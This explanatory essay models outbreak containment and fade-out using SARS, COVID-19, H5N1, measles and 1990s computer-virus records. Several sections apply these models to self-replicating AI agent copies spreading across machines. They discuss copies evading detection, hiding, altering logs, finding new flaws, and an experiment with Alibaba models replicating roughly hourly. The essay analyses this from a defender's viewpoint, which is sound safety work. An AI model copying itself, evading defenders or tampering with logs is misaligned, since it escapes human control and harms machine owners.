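Contact tracing looks for infected people through their links to known cases, instead of waiting for each one to fall ill and seek help. It has four steps:

1. Health workers detect a case, usually because someone has symptoms and tests positive.
2. They ask whom that person has met while infectious, and contact those people. This is *forward tracing*.
3. They may also look for the person or event that infected the case, and then for others infected there. This is *backward tracing*.
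4. They isolate the infected people they find and repeat the process for each of them.

Some cases are never isolated, and others infect people before they are isolated. Suppose each case would infect an average of 2.5 others without isolation, and health workers isolate 80% of cases early enough to prevent 70% of the infections those cases would cause. They prevent 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of all transmission. R, the average number of people each case infects, is then 2.5 × 0.44, or 1.1, so the outbreak can still grow.

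Backward tracing is especially useful when spread is uneven, because a person who infects many others is more likely to be the source of any given case. If R is 2 and the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution, the source of a detected case has infected an average of four other people. With a k of 0.1, the average is 22. Forward tracing from the same case leads to two people on average. The source may no longer be infectious, but the other people they infected may be at the same stage as the detected case, so tracers have to reach them quickly.

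### Why spread before symptoms matters so much

Isolation can't prevent infections that happen before anyone knows a person is ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, use θ for the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, whether they develop symptoms later or never do. If isolation starts as soon as symptoms appear and prevents a fraction ε of later transmission, the reproduction number becomes

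R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

With perfect isolation, ε is one and this is R0 × θ, the number of people a typical case infects while free of symptoms. Isolation alone can therefore guarantee containment only if θ is below 1/R0. The threshold is the same as for c, but it applies to the share of transmission prevented instead of the share of copies removed.

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases from published data. The last column multiplies the two.

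| Disease | R0 | θ | R with immediate, perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | below 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | up to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | up to 10.5 |
| HIV | 1 to about 5 | 80% to 100% | 0.8 to 5 |

The SARS range comes from Hong Kong, but R would stay below one even if R0 were 7, which is near the top of a wider set of estimates. Isolation alone would contain influenza only if R0 were below 3.3 when θ is 30%, or below 2 when θ is 50%.

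They then added tracing to the simulations. Tracing helped little when θ was very low, because isolation was already enough, or when θ was very high, because contacts had infected others before anyone could act. At intermediate values, tracing could reduce transmission by up to another factor of four, provided isolation was more than 90% effective. They concluded that isolation and tracing together should control smallpox even at its highest plausible R0, but that influenza would be very hard to control even if both were 90% effective. They expected the same measures would have done little against the early spread of HIV, though they did not consider backward tracing.

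These are best-case results, because health workers in the model act without delay. Delay has the same effect as a higher θ, since people keep infecting others after their symptoms start. In Hong Kong, SARS patients waited two days or more to enter hospital even after delays had shortened.

Fraser and colleagues also found that their equations sometimes greatly overestimated the benefit of tracing when isolation was imperfect. The equations treated isolation and tracing as independent, but health workers who miss a case usually miss that person's contacts too. The researchers therefore relied on simulations that followed each individual. An analyst who multiplies separate success rates for isolation and tracing could overestimate the benefit of tracing for the same reason.

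An advantage of θ is that investigators can estimate it early in an outbreak. They count the traced infections whose source had no symptoms at the time and divide by the total number of traced infections.

### Simulating containment from 5, 20 or 40 cases

Fraser and colleagues asked whether control would reduce the average number of people each case infected to below one. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, estimated how often control would succeed, including through luck. They published it that February, when it was still unclear how much people spread the virus before developing symptoms.

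They simulated outbreaks that started with 5, 20 or 40 cases, to represent outbreaks discovered at different sizes. Each case had a randomly drawn number of potential infections, with an average of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and a k of 0.16, taken from SARS. Each potential infection also had a randomly drawn time, and it happened only if the person who would transmit it was not yet in isolation.

Health workers in the model isolated traced contacts as soon as they developed symptoms. They isolated people missed by tracing later, on average 3.8 days after symptoms began in the short-delay scenario and 9.1 days after in the long-delay scenario. An outbreak counted as controlled if there were no new infections between weeks 12 and 16, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

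The main scenario had 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5, the short delay and 15% of transmission before symptoms. Tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks in that scenario. Changing only the delay, from short to long, lowered this to 31%. Changing only the share of infected people who never developed symptoms, to 10%, lowered it from 89% to 37%, because nobody in the model found or isolated them.

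The share of contacts that had to be traced to control most outbreaks rose steeply with R0. Tracing less than half was enough in most scenarios with an R0 of 1.5, but more than 70% had to be traced at an R0 of 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5.

When outbreaks started with five cases, health workers controlled more than 40% of them without any tracing. Much of this was luck, since the extinction equation gives a 32% chance that five lines with an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.16 would all die out even if nobody isolated. With 20 lines, the chance is only 1%. The end of a few small outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that tracing works. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, a later modelling study, started every simulated outbreak with 20 cases to minimise chance extinction.

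The model optimistically assumed that isolation always worked, that everyone with symptoms eventually came forward, and that health workers could trace any number of contacts. In many scenarios, 25 to 100 people developed symptoms in the worst week. With 20 contacts each, 100 cases would mean tracing 2,000 people. But the model also left out quarantine for contacts without symptoms, which would have helped containment.

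The paper's summary states that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough to contain an outbreak in most scenarios, while its discussion states that isolation and tracing alone would not be enough in most plausible ones. These conclusions seem to conflict, but both can be true if few health services can trace contacts as well as the first requires.

### What happened with SARS and COVID-19

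The SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 killed around 800 people before health workers contained it. COVID-19 has killed millions and still circulates. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues identify spread from people without symptoms as a key reason for the difference, as Fraser and colleagues' theory predicts.

For COVID-19, spread before symptoms turned out to be much more common than the 15% assumed in Hellewell and colleagues' main scenario. *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* fitted four models and estimated that, among people who developed symptoms, between 49% and 65% of the infections they caused happened beforehand. The best-fitting model gave the highest figure. With an R0 of 2.5, a share of 65% leaves R at about 1.6 even if everyone isolates as soon as they feel ill, compared with below 0.4 for a share of 15%.

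Tracing contacts and quarantining them before they fell ill could in principle make up the difference, but only if done quickly. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* describes a Dutch model in which physical distancing had already lowered R to 1.2 and 40% of transmission came before symptoms. Instant testing and complete tracing lowered R to 0.8, but if test results took three days or more, even perfect tracing couldn't bring it below 1. In *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, tracing made very little difference when it took more than six days on average.

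Some places contained COVID-19 at first. Hong Kong recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months of the pandemic. Taiwan stopped local transmission in early 2020, as Filonets, Solovchuk and colleagues (2021) describe in *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation*. Both combined tracing with other measures, so their success doesn't show what tracing achieved by itself.

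A systematic review of 32 studies, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, concluded that health workers had two to three days from the start of symptoms to isolate a case and quarantine at least 80% of that person's contacts. It rated the certainty of the observational evidence for tracing as very low and that of the modelling evidence as high, but the models show only that prompt and thorough tracing would work, not that a real health service could manage it.

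### A bird flu virus close to the threshold

The H5N1 bird flu virus occasionally infects people but has not spread steadily between them. In *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*, Avkan, Gokool and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if it spread slightly more easily between people. They surveyed people in Britain who work or live with birds, mostly poultry farmers, and used the contacts that 197 of them listed. Those 197 people averaged 4.6 contacts a day, more than people in a survey of the general population.

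In the model, 40% of infected people had no symptoms, and health workers traced 40% of the contacts of those with symptoms. Traced contacts isolated on the day they developed symptoms. With an R0 of 1.1, tracing lowered the average outbreak from 41 cases to 7. Even without tracing, more than three-quarters of outbreaks had at most ten cases, so most of the benefit came from preventing a few large outbreaks, the biggest of which had 5,705 cases.

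Modest tracing can have such a large effect because R0 was close to one. Lowering R from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces the average outbreak from 20 cases to 5. The same tracing would be much less effective against a virus with an R0 of 2.5. In the model, tracing also became less effective as the share of infected people without symptoms rose.

The simulated outbreaks may be too small. No run with an R0 below 0.2 produced a second case, but in an ordinary branching process with an R0 of 0.1, the first person would infect somebody about 9% of the time. The model multiplies each person's number of contacts by a fixed factor, which may have turned small results into zero. The reduction from tracing is probably more reliable than the outbreak sizes.

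H5N1 may also be easier to trace than ordinary influenza. *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans* suggests that it may take longer to cause symptoms and to pass from one person to the next, which would give health workers more time to trace contacts. How much more time they would have depends on how often people spread the virus before they feel ill, which is still uncertain.

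### What carries over to software copies

*Optimizing contact tracing for avian influenza in poultry flocks* applies tracing to whole flocks rather than people, and investigators could trace an AI agent from machine to machine in a similar way. There would still be a threshold for c, the number of copies at discovery would still matter, and finding the source would still help. The equivalent of θ would be the share of new copies that undetected copies install.

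Speed is the biggest difference. If copies multiply and disappear at steady rates, R is at most one when the average copy lasts no longer than it takes to install another. Defenders would therefore have to cut a copy's average life to five days if it installs another every five days, but to an hour if it installs one every hour.

In the experiment with the Alibaba models, each step took about 54 minutes. At that pace, a one-day delay would allow about 27 generations if there were enough suitable machines. Tracing by phone calls and interviews would be far too slow, so detection and isolation would have to be mostly automatic.

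Software copies also don't have symptoms. An agent that uses a processor heavily may attract attention, but a careful one might not, and θ could then be close to one. But defenders can scan many machines at once for a file or traffic pattern that all the copies share. Like mass testing for a virus, this can find copies that have no known link to a detected case. A successful scan could remove most copies at once, as a common shock would.

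Computer logs may record a copy's contacts more completely than a patient can remember theirs. But a copy that controls a machine might alter that machine's logs, and investigators may need permission from owners in several countries to read the others. It would be worth quickly finding the machine a copy came from, because it may hold stolen passwords that show where other copies went.

Isolation can be very effective against software, because a disconnected machine can't infect another over the network. It can also fail in ways that Hellewell and colleagues' model doesn't cover. An owner might restore the machine from a backup that still contains the copy, or a dormant copy might start running after the search has ended.

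Disease models also assume that cases don't react strategically to control measures. An AI agent that noticed other copies disappearing might hide, or try to spread before defenders reached it. Partial control could then make the remaining copies more successful, and the calculated chance of containment would be too high.

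## Checking whether an established replicator will later fade out

A replicator that defenders fail to contain may still die out later. If hosts become immune after infection, a large outbreak leaves few hosts that can still be infected. The number of copies then falls, sometimes to a handful, and chance can again cause extinction. Epidemiologists call this *fade-out*. The *critical community size* is the host population above which an infection usually persists without being reintroduced.

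In the simulated town of 1,000 people, where R0 was 2, a major outbreak typically infects about 800. Only a fifth of the town is then still susceptible, so R, the average number of people each new case infects, falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If births replace 2% of the population each year, it takes about 23 years for half the town to be susceptible again and R to return to one.

Measles can spread with far fewer susceptible people. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* cites a usual range of 12 to 18 for its R0, so R is above one whenever more than about 6% to 8% of people are susceptible. But its first wave also infects almost everyone. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007) reports that the virus infected entire populations within months when it reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, Fiji in 1875 and Greenland in 1951.

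They estimate that such a first epidemic lasts around half a year. With an R0 of 15 and the same birth rate, it would take about three and a half years for enough susceptible children to be born. The virus would die out long before then unless it could survive somewhere else. A new infection can therefore fail after its first wave even in a population large enough to sustain it once it has settled into a regular cycle.

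### The measles cycle

In that regular cycle, births add susceptible children. Once they make up more than 1/R0 of the population, each case infects more than one other person and an epidemic begins. A child who catches measles becomes infectious after about eight days, stays infectious for about five, and is then immune for life. The epidemic uses up susceptible children faster than births replace them, so R drops below one and cases decline until births bring R back to one. The next epidemic can grow only from the cases left at that low point, or trough.

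In England and Wales, large and small measles epidemics alternated from year to year until national vaccination began in 1968, according to *Measles in England and Wales--I* (1982). Schools helped drive the cycle. Reported cases were lowest each year around the time primary schools reopened after the summer, and transmission then rose.

The average number of people infected at any time equals the number of new infections per day multiplied by the number of days each lasts. Before vaccination, almost every child caught measles, so a city of 300,000 with 20 births per thousand people a year would have almost 6,000 infections a year. If each infection lasted 13 days from infection to recovery, about 214 people would be infected at any time on average. In a town of 10,000, the average would be seven, and the number infected would be much lower in a trough.

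### Why larger populations keep the infection

The formula for several founders also applies in a trough, because the infection disappears only if the chain of transmission from every remaining case dies out. Suppose one person in 2,000 is infected when an epidemic starts to decline, and R then stays at 0.8 for ten generations, or about four months. The table gives the chance that no cases remain at the end. The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the risk depends on population size.

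| Population | Infected at the start | Average left after ten generations | Fade-out, infectious periods vary widely | Fade-out, infectious periods all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 1 | 79% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 5 | 30% | 15% |
| 250,000 | 125 | 13 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 500,000 | 250 | 27 | 0.3% | 0.008% |

This threshold differs from R = 1. Measles dies out and can't return while vaccination keeps R below one. But when a small town loses measles in a trough, the fade-out isn't evidence that the town has become safe, because R may soon be above one again, and the next infected visitor can then start a new epidemic.

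Cullen, Korobeinikov and Walker (2003), in *Seasonality and critical community size for infectious diseases*, distinguish two kinds of fade-out. Influenza disappears from a population after each yearly epidemic, while measles used to disappear from populations too small to sustain it, regardless of how many susceptible people they contained.

### Bartlett's towns and Black's islands

The statistician M. S. Bartlett estimated the critical community size for measles in papers from 1957 and 1960. He counted a fade-out whenever three or more weeks passed without a new reported case. Since a measles infection lasts about 13 days, a gap that long usually means transmission has stopped, although unreported cases could have kept it going.

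*Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966) summarises Bartlett's results on measles fade-outs. Bartlett's mathematical model suggested that a city needed about 2,500 cases a year to avoid them. In records from British and American cities, measles faded out wherever there were fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 cases a year. Bartlett concluded that it would fade out in any city with fewer than 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants. A single chain of evenly spaced cases would need only 30 a year, so nearly all the other cases are needed to keep measles going through the troughs between epidemics.

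Bartlett recognised that measles might appear to persist in cities when travellers were actually bringing it back. Black therefore studied 19 island communities, where reintroduction was less common, using monthly reports from 1949 to 1964. The table shows some of these communities.

| Island community | Population | New susceptible children per year | Months with measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 16,700 | 100% |
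| Fiji | 346,000 | 13,400 | 64% |
| Iceland | 160,000 | 4,490 | 61% |
| Samoa | 118,000 | 4,440 | 28% |
| French Polynesia | 75,000 | 2,690 | 8% |
| Guam | 63,000 | 2,200 | 80% |
| Bermuda | 41,000 | 1,130 | 51% |
| Cook Islands | 16,000 | 678 | 6% |

Measles faded out on every island Black studied except Hawaii, and he thought cases brought in by travellers might have hidden some gaps in transmission even there. Guam and Bermuda had measles far more often than expected for their population size, probably because they had many military visitors and frequent flights.

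The comparison supports Bartlett's estimate but doesn't establish a precise threshold. Only Hawaii had more than 350,000 people, and reporting was poor. Fiji, for example, recorded about 8% of its likely cases. Black concluded that measles could fade out in a closely settled population of 350,000, and possibly in one of more than 500,000.

Among seven island groups with similar numbers of births, epidemics also lasted longer where people lived further apart. Slower spread leaves more susceptible people to infect later, so Black thought measles might persist in a smaller population if it was scattered, though probably not in one below 200,000.

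Chickenpox can persist in a community of fewer than 1,000 people. The virus stays dormant in people who have recovered and can become active again years later, after a new generation of susceptible children has been born. A replicator with dormant copies could survive a trough in the same way.

### Why early models predicted too much fade-out

For decades, models that included chance predicted more fade-outs than the records showed, so they overestimated the critical community size. Keeling and Grenfell (1997), in *Disease extinction and community size*, found that modelling the duration of infections more realistically brought the prediction much closer to the data.

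The simplest models assume that infected people recover at a constant rate, but real measles infections all last about the same time. As with new introductions, chance extinction is less likely when infectious periods are less variable. In the invented example above, the population needed to keep the risk of fade-out below 1% drops from about 390,000 to 240,000 when all infectious periods are equal.

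But the example holds the depth of the trough fixed. Regular infectious periods can also make epidemics swing more widely, which deepens the troughs and makes persistence less likely. The net effect depends on the rest of the model, including how strongly transmission varies with the seasons.

Conlan and Grenfell's simple model, with a birth rate of 20 per thousand, reproduces the general pattern in England and Wales but predicts slightly too many fade-outs. Models that treat age groups separately come closer. Differences between places also affect fade-out, because an epidemic that reaches some districts late lasts longer overall.

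### More hosts or faster spread can backfire

In Conlan and Grenfell's model, a higher birth rate usually helps an infection persist. Raising the rate from 20 to 40 births per thousand greatly reduced the critical community size. But between 15 and 30 births per thousand, the critical community size doubled as the birth rate rose. The extra children made the large epidemic in each two-year cycle larger, and it left fewer cases behind. Above about 30 births per thousand, the cycle became yearly and the troughs much shallower.

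Faster spread can have a similar effect. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* estimates that the virus needs about 10,000 to 70,000 camels to persist, depending on conditions. Higher transmissibility usually lowered that number, but it raised it when births were concentrated in one season and the camels mixed as a single population, probably because explosive epidemics used up nearly all the susceptible animals. The replicator with the highest R0 therefore isn't necessarily the most likely to last.

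### Rescue from other places

Measles can die out in a small town and later return from a city. Medical Xpress (2013) describes this pattern in historical US records. In the largest cities, births were frequent enough to sustain the infection, and no more than seven people in 1,000 were infected at the peak of an epidemic. In smaller cities, measles often died out, and susceptible children accumulated until the disease returned. Epidemics there could then infect as many as 25 people in 1,000 per week.

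A group of small towns can also keep an infection going without a large city. In the example above, with widely varying infectious periods, each town of 100,000 has a 30% chance of losing measles in a trough. If five such towns had their troughs at the same time and never infected one another, the chance that all five would lose it is 0.3%, the same as for one city of 500,000. If their epidemics peaked at different times, a town at its peak could send cases to one in its trough, and the infection would be even less likely to die out.

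*Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations* (Metcalf, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) estimated the size of this rescue effect by comparing 40 island countries with 138 others. After adjusting for vaccination, population, development and migration, it found that measles was about 1.5 times as likely to disappear from one year to the next in island countries as in the others (95% interval 1.07 to 2.16). The direction fits the theory, but the size is uncertain. The study counted a year with no reported cases as a disappearance, and some countries may have missed cases.

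Vaccination has two opposing effects on whether measles persists. It reduces the supply of susceptible children, as a lower birth rate would, and so makes local fade-out more likely. But after vaccination began in England and Wales, epidemics in different towns fell out of step, so a town that had lost the infection could more easily be reinfected from another. Conlan and Grenfell give this as one reason why moderate vaccination there barely changed the critical community size. They calculate that in a country with a high birth rate, partial vaccination could raise the critical community size considerably by replacing yearly epidemics with larger ones every two years.

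Metcalf and colleagues conclude that, when vaccines are scarce, ignoring communities below the critical size makes sense only if measles is rarely reintroduced. Some researchers had suggested ignoring these communities, reasoning that measles would die out there anyway.

### Sustained transmission or repeated importation

A country can have measles cases every month without sustaining transmission if travellers keep bringing the virus in. Health officials therefore check whether a single chain of infection has continued for a year. On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that a PAHO commission had concluded that the same genotype and lineage had circulated in each country without interruption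 for at least 12 months.

Canada had lost its measles elimination status a year earlier, after an outbreak that began in October 2024 and caused more than 6,400 cases. The Public Health Agency of Canada declared the outbreak over on 19 October, after more than two months without a linked case (*Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over*, 2026). Canada can regain its status once the outbreak strain has been absent for 12 months, and the agency expects travellers to keep bringing in other cases.

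Canada's chain of measles transmission lasted well over a year and then ended, so an infection can still die out after spreading for 12 months. This doesn't show that measles would have died out by itself, because health workers traced contacts and expanded access to vaccination throughout.

You can't tell from the number of cases whether transmission is sustained. *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (Contagion Live, 2026) reports more than 5,400 US cases in 2026. *Measles disease outbreaks are surging again globally in 2026* (Ly, 2026) reports that only 16 of the 2,318 US cases recorded by 23 July were in international visitors. But returning residents can also bring in measles, and one imported case can start a large outbreak. *Genomic and Epidemiologic Insights into Ongoing Measles Outbreak, Israel, 2025–2026* traced separate introductions into Israel from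 Russia, Vietnam and Belgium. One introduction from Belgium probably started most of the national outbreak, and the differences in outcome depended on local immunity.

Genetic sequences give better evidence. In June 2026, ProPublica compared more than 1,800 measles genomes. A virus collected in Utah in May 2026 differed at only 12 of nearly 16,000 genetic letters from one collected in January 2025, at the start of the Texas outbreak. The two were clearly close relatives, but sequences alone can't rule out that the virus left the country and came back with a traveller.

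Even a confirmed year-long chain doesn't prove that R is above one. A year is about 30 measles generations. If the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution and R is 0.8, about one imported case in 4,000 would start a chain that lasted that long. With an R of 0.95, about one in 74 would, so a country with a few hundred importations a year could expect several such chains. The 12-month rule is a reasonable warning that R is close to or above one, but it doesn't measure the critical community size.

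### Vulnerable machines as hosts

For software, infection and patching use up vulnerable machines, while new devices and newly found flaws replenish them. It also matters a great deal whether a machine can be reinfected after defenders remove a copy. Grenfell and Harwood (1997) compare infecting a host to colonising a habitat patch, and in the classic theory of such patches, an emptied patch can be colonised again. A machine that its owner has cleaned but not patched can likewise be reinfected, whereas a patched machine is immune, like a person who has recovered from measles, at least until someone finds another flaw.

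If most owners only clean their machines, the supply of hosts recovers quickly, so a deep trough is unlikely. Long-term survival then depends mainly on how extinction time grows with the number of hosts. If most owners patch their machines, a replicator that relies on one flaw could spread widely and then run out of machines to infect, as measles ran out of hosts on the islands.

The average number of AI copies can be calculated the same way. If copies took over five newly vulnerable machines a day and each copy ran for 20 days, about 100 would be running on average. If defenders cut each copy's life to two days and the copies still took over five machines a day, the average would be ten, and a tenfold drop in a trough would leave only one.

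But AI copies differ from measles in several ways. Measles gains new hosts at a fairly steady rate as children are born, whereas one newly found flaw can expose many machines at once and end a trough overnight. An AI agent that could find flaws itself would add to its own supply of hosts, which no virus can do. Reintroduction is also easy, because anyone who has kept the weights could start a new line after every running copy has gone.

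The analogy also lacks data. Bartlett had years of case reports from many cities of different sizes, and birth records that gave the supply of new hosts. To estimate a critical community size for AI copies, an analyst would need to know how many machines are vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, how quickly owners patch them, and how often new ones appear. Without those figures, an analyst can say what would make fade-out more likely, but not how many machines a line would need to persist. Records of ordinary computer viruses are the closest substitute, although most of them needed far less powerful hardware.

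## Testing the theory on computer viruses that never spread

By 1998 people had written about 20,000 computer viruses, but only a few hundred had ever been found on an ordinary user's machine. If each virus counts as one introduction of a replicator, the rest form a large record of failures to compare with the theory. The record's usefulness depends on how many of those viruses anyone released, and on why the released ones died out.

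### The zoo and the wild

Anti-virus researchers called their collections of viruses the *zoo*, and described a virus that was infecting ordinary users' computers as *in the wild*. They exchanged samples, so a virus could reach every major collection without infecting an ordinary user's computer.

The WildList, which the researcher Joe Wells began publishing in July 1993, was the standard record of viruses in the wild. Participants, mostly from anti-virus companies, could report a virus only if they had received a sample from a real incident and identified it. A virus joined the main list once two participants had reported it. Wells (1999), in *PC Viruses in the Wild*, put viruses with a single report in a supplement and noted that many were confined to one region. According to Virus Bulletin's *WildLists*, testers expected an anti-virus product to detect every virus on the main list.

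The table combines figures from the WildList, starting with *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995), and IBM's High Integrity Computing Laboratory. The laboratory published its counts in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992), *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) and *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research* (White, 1998).

| Date | Known viruses | Viruses in circulation | Source |
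|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1991 | Over 700 | 15–20% ever seen in monitored companies; 83 seen during 1991 | Kephart and White |
| January 1995 | – | 106 on the main WildList | The WildList |
| Mid-1995 | Thousands | Under 10% ever seen in monitored companies; about 110 seen in the past year | White and colleagues |
| October 1998 | About 20,000 | A few hundred ever seen | White |
| September 1999 | – | 148 on the main WildList | Wells |

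The number of known viruses grew almost thirtyfold in seven years, but the main WildList grew by only 40% between 1995 and 1999, even though its participants increased from 16 to 56. The share of viruses that reached the wild therefore fell from 15–20% to perhaps 1% or 2%. Either new viruses were worse at spreading, or conditions had become harder for them, or more of them were going straight into collections without being released.

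Absence from the WildList didn't prove that a virus had failed. Bontchev's *The WildList—Still Useful?* describes a virus, Groov.A, that sent a file to his company's server whenever it copied itself on a Windows 98 machine. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, and Bontchev estimated that they came from tens of thousands of computers. In the same period, the company received two samples that it could report to the WildList. A virus on a few hundred computers could easily have gone unlisted.

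Presence on the list wasn't always reliable either. Two participants might report the same incident if their companies were business partners. For years, the organisers also relied on participants to remember which viruses they had *not* seen in the past eight months, so extinct viruses tended to stay on the list.

### Kephart and White's model

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published a model of how computer viruses spread in 1991. It treats computers as points in a network, with links between those that exchange software. Each day, an infected computer has some chance of infecting another (the virus's "birth rate"), and its owner has some chance of finding and removing the virus (the "death rate"). A cleaned computer can be infected again.

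The threshold is again an R of one, where R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. Viruses above it can still die out early by chance. For a virus that starts on one computer, White gives the chance of spreading widely as 1 − 1/R, which is Whittle's result for diseases.

The network mainly affects how a virus spreads after it takes off. When people exchange disks mostly with the same few colleagues, an infected computer's contacts soon have the virus too, so growth can be closer to linear than exponential. The number of infected computers eventually levels off, when owners remove the virus as fast as it spreads. If every computer is equally likely to infect every other, White's formula also gives the share infected at that level. A virus with a birth rate five times its death rate would take off in 80% of introductions and then level off at 80% of computers.

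### What they measured

To measure how common viruses were, the IBM researchers monitored a fixed group of several hundred thousand PCs in large companies, many of them in the United States. Employees used anti-virus software and reported infections to a central office, which recorded the date, the place, the virus and the number of machines affected.

The researchers counted incidents separately from infected machines. An incident began when a virus came in from outside, and it included every PC the virus then reached. The number of incidents measured how common a virus was in the outside world, and the size of each incident measured how well it spread inside a company. A survey by the research firm Dataquest had not clearly separated incidents from infected machines, and Kephart and White complain that newspapers then made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

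When companies first introduced these measures, the average incident involved 3.4 PCs. By 1991 the average was 1.6, and 80% of incidents involved one PC or none, because staff had caught the infected disk in time. Under Miller's formula for the average size of an outbreak, 1/(1 − R), these averages correspond to an R of about 0.7 at first and 0.4 in 1991. The true values were probably somewhat higher, since the averages include incidents that infected no PCs. Viruses kept entering these companies but, with R below 1, could not sustain themselves there.

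By the end of 1991, most of the viruses the researchers had seen had appeared only once or twice. Two viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34% of that year's incidents, and the ten most common caused 69%. Even the successful viruses were rare. In the last quarter of 1991, only about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus of any kind from outside the company.

We can't tell from these records how many viruses died out by chance, because those that did usually infected only a few computers. An outbreak on two home computers, for example, would have had almost no chance of reaching the monitored companies.

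### The puzzle of low prevalence

The low infection rates don't fit the simple model. If a virus levels off at 1% of computers, its R must be about 1.01. An R of 1.02 would double its prevalence, and an R of 2 would put it on half of all computers. Hundreds of viruses by different writers would all need an R just above one. White calls that coincidence "too remarkable to believe" and concludes that something is wrong with the model.

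He considers the possibility that conditions change before viruses level off. That could explain why successful viruses stayed rare, but not why so few succeeded. He also suggests that some groups of computers may be much more prone to infection than others and keep reinfecting the rest.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks in which most computers have a few links and a small number have very many. Suppose the average computer has six links, and a virus crosses each link at 0.065 times the rate at which owners remove it. If every computer had exactly six links, an infected one would infect about 0.4 others and the virus would die out. In the uneven network, their formula predicts that the virus would persist on about 1% of computers.

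In that model, few introductions succeed and successful viruses stay rare, without fine-tuning R. A virus that starts on a computer with six links has a 72% chance of disappearing before it infects another computer. But many of the viruses in the data spread by floppy disk, and the researchers had no map of who exchanged disks with whom. They inferred that the network was uneven partly from indirect evidence, the similar survival patterns of all types of virus.

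### Rival explanations for the missing viruses

Many viruses may never have been released into the wild. Bontchev reports that virus writers used to want popular scanners to detect their creations by name, and later wanted them to appear on the WildList. To get a virus into a scanner, a writer only had to get a sample to a researcher. The estimated failure rate depends heavily on how many viruses went only to researchers. Of about 700 viruses known in 1991, the IBM researchers had seen roughly 120. If writers released all 700, 83% failed to reach the monitored companies. The failure rate falls to 66% if they released only 350, and to zero if they released only the 120.

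Other viruses were probably too poor at copying themselves to last. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives this as part of the reason so few appeared in incidents. A virus can copy itself often and still have a low R, because a copy counts towards R only if it starts an infection on another computer. Groov.A, which infected Word documents, made an average of five to seven copies before someone discovered the infection. If one copy in ten started an infection on another computer, its R would be about 0.6.

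Changes in computers could also push R below one. White and colleagues trace several cases:

- Brain infected floppy disks but not hard disks. It spread well when people started their computers from floppies, and almost vanished once most PCs had hard disks.
- Stoned spread only through a computer's main floppy drive. It had started on 5.25-inch disks, and it declined as new computers came with 3.5-inch drives.
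- Jerusalem infected program files. It was one of the most common viruses in 1990, but the researchers saw only five incidents in 1994. When a virus of this type was in memory, Windows often failed to start, so users had to get rid of it even if they didn't know it was there.

The evidence for the effect of Windows is unusually good because the IBM researchers used that effect to make a forecast. In 1994 they predicted that viruses that infect program files would continue to decline, while boot viruses, which load when the computer starts and usually let Windows run, would continue to rise. By the second quarter of 1995, boot viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents, up from about half three years earlier. Most of this evidence concerns viruses that were already established, but a new file virus released in 1994 would have faced the same hostile conditions from the start.

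Anti-virus software helped greatly inside the monitored companies, but White and colleagues, who developed such software themselves, concluded that it had not caused the main changes in virus prevalence worldwide. Even old scanners could detect all the common viruses, yet some were spreading while others declined. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reached a similar view from Virus Bulletin's reports on 814 viruses between 1996 and 2000. After the first two months, the characteristic lifetime of a virus was about 14 months for boot viruses and those that infect documents, and six to nine months for file viruses, even though updates that could detect a new virus usually came out within days or weeks.

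There were two exceptions. A media scare about Michelangelo, a virus due to erase data on 6 March 1992, led huge numbers of people to check their computers before that date. They found about three times as many copies of another virus, Stoned, as of Michelangelo, and reports of all viruses fell for a few months before rising again. The checks removed many copies at once, but not enough to wipe out the common viruses. By the late 1990s, anti-virus companies could also respond within hours to new variants of viruses that infect documents. Bontchev says that such variants often spread quickly inside the company where they arose, but almost never left it before an update wiped them out.

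Chance must have ended some virus lines. Under White's formula, a virus with an R of 1.25 that started on one computer would die out 80% of the time. If reproduction was very uneven, a virus with a higher R could have been just as likely to die out. But chance is a poor explanation for the failure of viruses that started on many computers. If 20 people had downloaded an infected program, and their copies had failed independently, a virus with an R of 1.25 would have died out only about 1% of the time.

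### What would separate bad luck from a low R

The clearest test would be to release the same virus many times and count how often it takes off, since it will fail every time if R is below one. Nobody could ethically do this on strangers' computers, but a complete list of past releases would serve the same purpose if it included several releases of the same virus. Neither the IBM studies nor the WildList provides such a list, because both begin with infections that somebody found.

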